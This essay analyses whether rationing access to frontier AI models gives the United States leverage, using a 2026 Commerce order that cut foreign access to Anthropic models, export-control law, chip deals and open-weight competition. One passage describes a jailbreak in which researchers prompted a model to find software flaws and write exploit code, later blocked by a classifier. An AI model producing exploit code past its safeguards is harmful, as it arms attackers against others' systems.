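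After one cut-off, other governments have more reason to believe the next threat, which adds to Washington's leverage. They also have more reason to find another supplier, which reduces it. The first effect is immediate, while new contracts and data centres take time, so leverage could rise for a year or two and then decline. Woodward and Rogoyski stress the decline: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, most likely Chinese ones.

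The sender also has to consider retaliation. Suppose American companies earn $600 million a year in the target country. Washington might accept losing that, but not if the target could also do $5 billion of damage to American industry. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI companies need. A Dutch threat to stop supplying those machines would face the same tests as an American threat. The Netherlands would lose a great deal of revenue, and ASML depends on American components. Each side might doubt that the other would act first, in which case an American threat to cut off Dutch users would achieve little. Kenya has no comparable way to hurt American companies, so its protection depends much more on how good its outside option is.

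## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models

As of December 2026, Washington had on one occasion ordered an American company to end foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By that night, no customer anywhere could use either model.

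### What the letter ordered

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg, which obtained the letter and whose report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa counted, as did some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

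Anthropic had no way to apply such a rule. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have missed the French engineer and shut out Americans travelling abroad. The order also took effect immediately, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes, so the company suspended both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

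### A disputed reason

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter. But the letter did not explain what had raised that fear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

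The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this gave users a working cyber weapon. Rozenshtein relays Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls only after the company refused.

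Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In Anthropic's later tests of other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved the release.

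Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and wanted access to its product restored, but the comparisons were specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to repeat. The government's public case remained general. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He did not describe the evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026).

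The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most because its weights are public. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get by downloading a Chinese model. The government could reply that it was worried about the next jailbreak, which might unlock abilities that only Mythos had. That worry was reasonable, since Anthropic expected someone to find a broader jailbreak eventually, but it would have applied equally on launch day.

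Some people suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication. Nobody has shown that the quarrel caused the order, but if it did, allied governments lost access because of a domestic dispute they could not have prevented.

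### How an export rule reached a hosted service

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It had never sent one that covered all foreigners.

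The letter cited two authorities, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered Germans and Canadians. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

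The order covered foreigners in the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a Texas laboratory that releases controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer is treated as exporting it to India. The rule fits a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights. But a customer only sends questions and reads answers, and the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

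The department's rules support the same conclusion. It has classified cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software services.

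The government could respond with two arguments. The first is that large-scale access gradually transfers the technology through distillation. The second is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains the information someone needs to develop a controlled item, such as hacking software. The second argument is stronger, but it supports blocking only dangerous answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

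Export law helped the government in one respect, because the Export Control Reform Act lacks the exemption for "informational materials" found in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But the export regulations exclude software that is already widely available, which gave Anthropic a possible defence.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that using a hosted model is not an export. The department withdrew the order a week later, leaving the question unsettled. Anthropic had objected to the order but complied within hours, because it faced immediate penalties and could not get a court ruling as quickly. Foreign customers therefore get little protection when an order's legal basis is weak, because the service would already have been off for weeks by the time a judge might eventually find the order unlawful.

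The procedure was just as quick. Kessler said "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said this one had no interagency review. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had skipped a notice process that the 2018 law requires. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

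### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily, and access came back in stages.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The listed organisations, with talks continuing about others |

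On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to the entities listed in an annex to the letter. The exemption covered those entities' foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the text Tech Policy Press quotes. An American bank on the list could therefore let a German analyst in its office use the model, but a German bank could not. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope" of the controls.

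A second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed list, the company promised officials early access to test important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so not all of it counts as a concession.

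Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. Users worldwide got Fable 5 back in a slightly more restrictive form. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

### GPT-5.6

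On the day Lutnick partly lifted the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release to vetted partners. Anthropic, by contrast, had been required to obtain a licence.

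The cut-off may have been a routine use of a new procedure. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release. The order also lets officials and developers choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler testified that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that procedure, which suggests that developers had another reason to cooperate.

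A government request to narrow a launch is harder for foreign customers to notice than the June order, because it doesn't stop anyone's software from working. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, users lost a model they already had, and their governments complained the same weekend. A request also imposes no licence requirement that could be challenged in court.

### Allies, customers and Beijing

Britain lobbied the White House for an exemption. Several outlets reported that the request had "zero chance", but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* attributes the phrase to one unnamed source in the Telegraph. The same article says officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, and Fable 5 did return everywhere at once.

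The European Commission's first response was mild. Euronews (2026) reported that its spokesperson acknowledged the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and according to The Decoder, the Commission warned that restrictions must "not be discriminatory". Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The EU then raised the matter with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the models off rather than the company that made them.

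The most serious losses were probably in cyber defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, though it is unclear how many foreign organisations had been using Mythos 5 in its first three days. The Next Web lists ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off, but also reports that the agency was still negotiating for access. In June, ENISA therefore probably lost only the prospect of access. It began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than two months after the order ended, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

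JPMorgan cut off Anthropic access for its Hong Kong staff on 18 June, according to a Reuters headline listed in Tech Diplomacy Now's *Frontier AI Access Restrictions Become a Global Policy Issue*. The order did not require the bank to do so, because the two models it covered were already offline, and the bank may have had other reasons. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the US administration to lift the restrictions.

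Beijing had less to complain about, since Anthropic does not officially serve China. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 16, 2026* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's published transcript for the following Tuesday, does not mention the cut-off, and neither does the transcript for June 17. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an opinion article published later in the state-run China Daily, called such controls "naive and futile".

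### Did anyone switch?

Four days after the cut-off, Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected it to help open models, particularly cheap Chinese ones. There appears to be no public count of customers who switched because of the cut-off. Sureka cites OpenRouter figures showing that four of its five most popular models in the first two weeks of June were Chinese, but these mostly cover usage before the order, which came on the evening of June 12.

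Later data can't show whether the cut-off had an effect either. Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek in June, but it emphasised the savings. Chinese models had already been gaining users for more than a year, so any effect of the cut-off could be hidden in that trend.

The cut-off probably had only a small effect. Customers had used Fable 5 for just three days, too little time for most companies to build anything that depended on it. They could also go back to Opus 4.8, which many had presumably been using the week before, without signing a new contract or testing a Chinese model. The cut-off is therefore weak evidence of how well Chinese open-weight models would replace American models if Washington withdrew all of them.

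The political response is easier to document than any new spending. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), with proposals for European digital autonomy. Some European researchers wanted large joint investments, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. None of these proposals came with a budget that can be traced to the June order. Multinational organisations also began reviewing their rules on AI access, according to Tech Diplomacy Now, but nobody has published figures on how many contracts changed.

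### Capacity without a demand

The order showed that the government can control the provider, which is one condition for leverage. The government stopped a private company's service worldwide in a few hours, without a new law or court approval, and over the company's stated objections.

The episode was much weaker evidence of how much a cut-off hurts. In the earlier illustration, a year of frontier access is worth 100 to a bank's software team. If Opus 4.8 was worth 95 to the bank, it lost 5 × 18/365, or about 0.25, from 18 days without Fable 5. A cyber agency that valued Opus 4.8 at only 60 would have lost about 2. But the letter said "until further notice", so nobody knew in advance that the order would last 18 days. Over a full year, the bank would have lost 5 and the agency 40. A threat to withdraw every American model would be more serious still.

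The order was also too broad to be useful in bargaining. Both American and foreign customers lost access to the models, which gave American companies and members of Congress a reason to press for a quick end. An order aimed at a single country would avoid most of that problem, but it is untested whether the government would keep foreign customers cut off for six months while American labs lost the revenue.

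No report describes the United States making a demand of any foreign state, publicly or privately, though it may have done so in secret. Britain and the European Union both asked the White House for access, which gave American officials an obvious opportunity to ask for something in return, perhaps on trade or Chinese equipment. From what is known of the talks, these allies seem to have been seeking an exemption from a security measure that was not aimed at them.

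Access returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier and accepted closer government involvement in its releases. The pressure worked on an American company that had a specific complaint to answer and officials to negotiate with every day. Ministries in London and Brussels had no such complaint or negotiations, so the June order is not evidence that concessions from them would have restored access any sooner.

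## What the United States gains and loses by rationing access

The June order was unusual because it took away access that customers already had. More often, American companies and officials ration access by deciding who gets it initially. A government that wants access has a reason to please whoever decides, so selective access could give the United States leverage without cutting anyone off. In practice, these companies and officials have mostly asked for better security, and the clearest policy change they have won came in return for chips.

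### Who gets in

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. It required the work to be defensive and offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

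These terms apply to organisations, not states. A Japanese power company could qualify without any promise from the Japanese government, and an allied government's own agencies could all lack access.

Early access proved valuable in June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview when the order shut down the newer versions. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the British government were still asking for access, even though Britain's AI Security Institute regularly tests leading American models. Neither Britain nor the EU is known to have changed a policy in exchange for access.

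OpenAI has restricted some of its models too. *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026) mentions a rival cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that OpenAI had released for testing by early June. When Washington approved the first partners for GPT-5.6 later that month, it had a natural opportunity to ask a foreign government for something, but there is no report that it did.

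### Rules about country and ownership

The companies also exclude whole countries. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, although Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to some Chinese customers through its own cloud. In September 2025, Anthropic, which already excluded users by location, also barred any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore can't use Claude, but a Singapore company with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder can, unless the shareholder controls it in some other way.

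An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic wanted the rule to stop Chinese firms from reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries. It didn't offer to lift the rule in return for anything, and Beijing changed no policy because of it. Washington also has less leverage under the rule, because it can't threaten to cut off Chinese companies that have already lost access to Claude.

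### American packages for export

By contrast, one federal programme promotes American AI abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer packages with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Officials present the approved packages to foreign buyers.

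The terms are strict, but they mostly bind the sellers. The lead company must be American, and officials presume that the hardware meets their standard if at least 51 percent of its value is American. The owner of a closed model must be at least 51 percent American-owned. A package may include a foreign open-weight model, such as a French one, if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it, but it can't include a Chinese model. Companies from a "country of concern" can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. Their hardware isn't banned outright, but the sellers have to disclose it. A Kenyan ministry that buys a package therefore gets no Chinese model, though some of the hardware may be Chinese, and its government doesn't have to remove Chinese equipment from the rest of the country.

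The programme started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and confusion before applications opened in April. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), and in November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that approved packages can get diplomatic help, faster export-licence reviews and referrals for federal finance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five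 layers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Approving them wouldn't harm trade, but it would give Washington no leverage over the buyers, because the sales didn't depend on its support. CNAS (2025), a Washington think-tank, recommended concentrating public money on "swing markets", countries that matter strategically but where private companies may invest too little. A subsidised offer would give Washington more to bargain with there than in Germany or Japan, where American companies sell without help.

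### Chips come with firmer terms

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced on 23 November 2026 that it would authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run there. The deal includes rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on customers. The department doesn't mention any change in Qatar's foreign policy. It cites an economic partnership that it values at $1.2 trillion or more and that includes Qatari investment in the United States, but that partnership was agreed in May 2025, 18 months before the chip deal, and covers much more than AI.

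The United Arab Emirates went further by accepting limits on its cooperation with China to get American processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In the same rule, the bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This explicit threat is leverage in the strict sense because it backs a demand with a penalty. Companies with American parents are exempt from the licence if they meet reporting requirements, so the easiest way for Malaysia to get more chips is to host an American company's data centre. Washington can regulate that data centre more easily than a Malaysian company's.

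No comparable threat to a state over model access is public.

### What net leverage would require

The United States could still have unused leverage from its AI models. It has net leverage if it gains more by controlling access than it loses. That requires a lasting lead in work that governments care about, with only poor substitutes available. Washington must also be able to direct the companies, and to use its leverage without destroying it.

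Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), argues that China has kept the gap to six to eight months only by relying more on American technology. He cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models. If he is right, the November chip rule and the labs' defences against distillation should preserve or widen the American lead.

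Lawfare argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed despite three years of tightening chip restrictions, though nobody knows how small it would have been without them. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. The United States would therefore have to keep developing more capable models to stay ahead. Washington could offer a foreign government access to Mythos in return for a concession, but the offer would lose most of its value within a year unless it also covered later models.

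The lead clearly matters to governments in cyber defence. Glasswing's first partners found about 200 serious flaws each on average, and British and European officials took their requests for access to the White House. But Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. A government with few security engineers might gain less from a list of 5,000 flaws than from the staff to fix the worst 50. Outside security, Hsu of the Hudson Institute argues that frontier advances mean little if China wins commercial use with open models. His claim is too strong for a country that wants new drugs or materials, but it fits most of what ministries do.

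Chinese models are good substitutes for American ones for most users, but poor substitutes for a few important users. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) puts them at about 90 percent of American capability for a fraction of the cost, but the gap varies widely by task. Kimi K3, for example, is weak at browser attacks. McGuire adds that K3 needs specialised chips, almost all of them American, and that Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens was higher than that of some versions of the American flagships. A government without its own hardware may therefore find that a Chinese substitute is not cheap and still leaves it dependent on Washington.

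Washington can stop American companies from giving foreigners access to their models. Anthropic called the June order disproportionate but still disabled the models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Using access to reward a friendly government is harder, because an American company would have to admit a customer, share its limited computing power and perhaps accept a lower price. A diplomat would have chosen different partners for Glasswing than Anthropic did, because Anthropic chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do.

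Political pressure also limits how long an order can last. According to another Lawfare article, American export policy is unstable because the controls hurt the companies on which the country's lead depends. Officials tighten the controls until the companies suffer, then relax them. Foreign governments can see this pattern too, so one that faces a cut-off may decide to wait a few weeks, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The threat of a cut-off gives the United States little leverage over a government that expects to outlast it.

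The June cut-off was too brief to show whether denying access destroys the leverage it relies on. Lawfare suggests that trying to preserve a lead by denying access may speed its erosion. This is plausible for chips, because Chinese companies had to develop alternatives. But a foreign bank that loses access to Claude can switch to an alternative that already exists. The United States is therefore likely to lose customers sooner by denying access to models than it did by denying chips, but those customers can also come back sooner.

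The conditions hold best for advanced cyber work, where the American lead is long, governments care about the capability, and open models are weak. The conditions hold poorly for translation, office work and most programming. American officials who say the AI lead gives the United States leverage in general are claiming more than the evidence supports, but claims of leverage over a few security agencies may well be right.

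### The bet on the frontier

In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Williams (2026) argues that the United States has bet on leading through frontier models, a strategy that could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models eventually to handle 95 percent of companies' requests, leaving 5 percent to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less.

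Those two figures support the bet as well as undermining it. Suppose an ordinary request costs $1 with an open model and $50 with a frontier model. Out of 100 requests, the 95 that go to open models cost $95 and the other five cost $250:

frontier share of spending = 250 ÷ (250 + 95) = 72 percent

The American companies would lose almost all the traffic but keep nearly three quarters of the revenue. If the frontier model cost only ten times as much, they would keep 34 percent. Their share depends on whether customers continue to pay a large premium for the hardest work.

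Supporters of the bet expect they will, because frontier capability becomes more valuable as it grows. A model that writes a slightly better memo is worth a small premium, but one that finds a flaw in a power grid's software before an attacker does, or designs a drug that no other model could, may be worth almost any price. If progress speeds up, a six-month lag also means a bigger gap in ability than it used to.

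But each ability also gets cheaper over time. Once an open model matches last year's frontier, work that only the best model could do a year ago no longer requires a frontier model. The value of the frontier grows only if the newest abilities are worth more than the ones that have just become cheap. That has probably been true of cyber work in 2026, but it is much less obvious for a bank's software team, whose hardest problems don't get harder every six months.

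Even if the supporters are right, their argument is mainly about American advantage. The CSIS argument is more damaging to a strategy of leverage, which only works if foreign users depend on American models.

### Counting the costs

The most obvious cost of rationing is lost revenue. Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, so a lab that loses foreign sales saves only the cost of serving those customers, and most of the remaining loss comes out of the money for its next model. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* argues that China's free models already threaten American innovation by removing the profit that makes reaching the frontier worthwhile. Rationing would take away more of that profit, whether or not the free models are a deliberate Chinese strategy. Restricting Mythos to a few hundred organisations costs little by comparison, because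 the public can still buy Fable.

The United States also loses, more slowly, when allies diversify their AI suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes control of AI within one's own borders as a once-niche concern that many countries now share. The export programme partly responds to this concern, but Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises an argument by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri that many countries would rather define sovereignty for themselves than accept Washington's definition. A ministry that wants to be able to keep a system running during a dispute won't be satisfied with a data centre in its own capital if an American company can still switch the service off.

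Users in poorer countries may never become American customers. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that African developers choose models by affordability, access and agency, and that Washington is missing this race while it competes at the frontier. A price that a Nairobi start-up can't afford excludes it just as a rule would. Rationing by nationality would also make access to American models less certain for such users, many of whom already find them too expensive.

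Influence over standards is the hardest loss to measure. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards spread with American products, and the USCC notes that techniques from Chinese labs have already become standard in the industry. When a university teaches its students to adapt Qwen, they learn Alibaba's design choices. But a technical standard can stay in use even after customers switch away from the product that introduced it. Many companies, including DeepSeek, let customers send requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. The format is a successful American standard, but its wide use also makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI.

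### Four combinations

Whether rationing pays depends on what China does. The earlier illustration gave three users a frontier service worth 100 a year and estimated what each would lose in a cut-off. A user that doesn't have access faces a different sum. It has already set up an open model, so if Washington lets it in, it has to pay to switch:

gain from admission = value of frontier access − value of the current model − cost of switching

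The table assumes that switching costs the same in both directions. All the figures are for the first year.

| | American access is broad: loss from a cut-off | American access is rationed: gain from admission |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese releases continue | Bank 18, cyber agency 60, translation office 5 | Bank 2, cyber agency 30, translation office none |
| Chinese releases stopped a year ago | Bank 38, cyber agency 75, translation office 5 | Bank 22, cyber agency 45, translation office none |

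In every case, a user that already has access can lose more from being cut off than an excluded user can gain from being let in. For the bank and the cyber agency, the difference is twice the cost of switching, because that cost discourages them from leaving while they have access and from returning after they have switched. This matters less over several years, since users pay the cost once, but excluding them still reduces the leverage that exclusion is supposed to create.

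**Chinese releases continue and American access is broad.** Foreign governments do best in this case. Washington could threaten the bank with a loss of 18, enough to win at most a small concession. Beijing has almost no leverage over anyone content with an American model. American companies earn the most revenue and keep the most users.

If Chinese releases continue and the United States rations access to its models, Washington has leverage over security agencies that want access, but hardly any over banks. Beijing's position improves because the banks that Washington excludes now depend on new Chinese releases. A year-long halt in those releases would reduce the value of their open model from 90 to 70, whereas a bank that used Claude would barely be affected. Beijing could not easily use this dependence to make demands of a single country, such as Brazil, because it can't withhold an openly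 published model from that country alone.

December 2026 falls between these two cases. The public can use Fable, while only selected organisations can use Mythos.

**If Chinese releases stop and American access is broad,** American leverage is greatest, since the bank would lose 38 and the cyber agency 75 in a cut-off. This scenario is realistic, because the options Beijing discussed in July went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). But China could still sell hosted access or license private copies, so Washington would be the better of two suppliers, not the only one. A government that trusted neither could use the option of buying from one to bargain with the other.

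**If Chinese releases stop and American access is rationed,** both powers choose their customers. Beijing can then reward or punish individual countries, for example by licensing its best models only to members of its World AI Cooperation Organisation. Washington has leverage over the states that most want American models, and Beijing has leverage over those that Washington turns away. Countries that neither power supplies fall furthest behind and have the strongest reason to fund their own models.

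If China stops releasing open models, the United States gains most by keeping access to its own models broad. Users would then lose more if they were cut off, because they would have fewer alternatives, and American companies would still collect the revenue. Rationing is better justified as a safety measure, for models that could do serious harm if misused, than as a way to win concessions.

### When Americans publish weights too

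American open-weight models complicate this result. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish them, and several have.

| Model | Released | Limits on its use as a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Disappointing quality; the licence withheld rights from companies based in the EU |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS | August 2025 | Permissive licence, but small and by now old |
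| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family | From December 2025 | Unusually open about its data, but behind the leading Chinese models |
| Reflection's Beam | 2026 | Behind the leading Chinese models |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Limited commercial terms; weaker than Meta's closed flagships |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | About six months behind the closed frontier |

Meta has also published Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives as an example of a model that runs on a personal device. The Llama 4 licence shows that an American company can ration access to open weights too, at least among users who comply with its terms.

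As long as Chinese releases continue, the American ones change the four cases only a little. Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Ergo, so a user who wants the strongest substitute will choose Kimi. Ergo matters more to buyers that can't use Chinese models, such as suppliers to the Pentagon.

American open releases have a large effect if the Chinese stop theirs. The table assumes that open models were about six months behind when the Chinese releases stopped. If Amazon or Meta keeps publishing models of that standard, the bank's loss from an American cut-off stays at 18 instead of rising to 38, which reduces Washington's leverage over the bank by 20 points. If the bank relied on Chinese weights, the American releases would also prevent the 20-point decline that a Chinese halt would otherwise cause, so Beijing would lose its leverage too.

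That is a good trade if a government mainly wants to keep other countries out of China's influence, but a poor one if it wants to coerce them itself. Most American supporters of open weights have the first aim. Brookings calls policies that hold back American open models the greatest potential threat to the country's AI leadership. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that publish weights, so that they can compete with Chinese labs that have become the global default. The letter that Microsoft published likewise measures leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy, not by a single frontier model.

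Washington would keep some power even then. If only American companies still published strong weights, it could threaten to cut off hosted access and stop the next open release, although it has no ready legal means of stopping a release. It would also keep most of its leverage in cyber work. McGuire warns that open models could become a serious risk once they are as capable as Mythos. American companies are therefore unlikely to publish the weights of their best models for hacking, and Meta already keeps its strongest models closed. A foreign bank could manage with Ergo or Muse Spark Open, but a cyber agency would still have to ask Anthropic for access.

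## What a trailing country can do

A government whose cyber agency has to ask Anthropic for access is in a weak position, but some governments can do more about it than others. China is only months behind the United States, trains its own models and controls materials that American industry needs. Kenya has no frontier developer and sells little that American AI companies can't buy elsewhere. Most countries are in a position closer to Kenya's, though a few, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, make things that every AI company depends on.

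The value of any precaution depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the gap is wide, Washington has the motive and the means to keep the best models from others. If the gap is narrow, a country loses little by using the models it can download. A government has to choose its precautions before it knows how fast progress will be or how wide the gap will be.

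Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps substitutes for a few strategic inputs, such as computing power, data or models, and accepts dependence for the rest. By this standard, a country becomes subordinate when it has no alternative, even if it makes much of its technology at home.

### One large model for one ministry

Suppose a ministry with 5,000 staff wants to run Kimi K3 on its own machines. The model's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of chip memory. Each copy therefore needs two linked servers, which leaves about 1.8 terabytes for the requests being processed. The ministry also wants a second copy so that a broken part doesn't stop everyone's work, which brings the total to four servers and 32 chips.

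| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $2.4 million, replaced after four years | $600,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 80 kilowatts at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $105,000 |
| Repairs and support | 10 percent of the purchase price | $240,000 |
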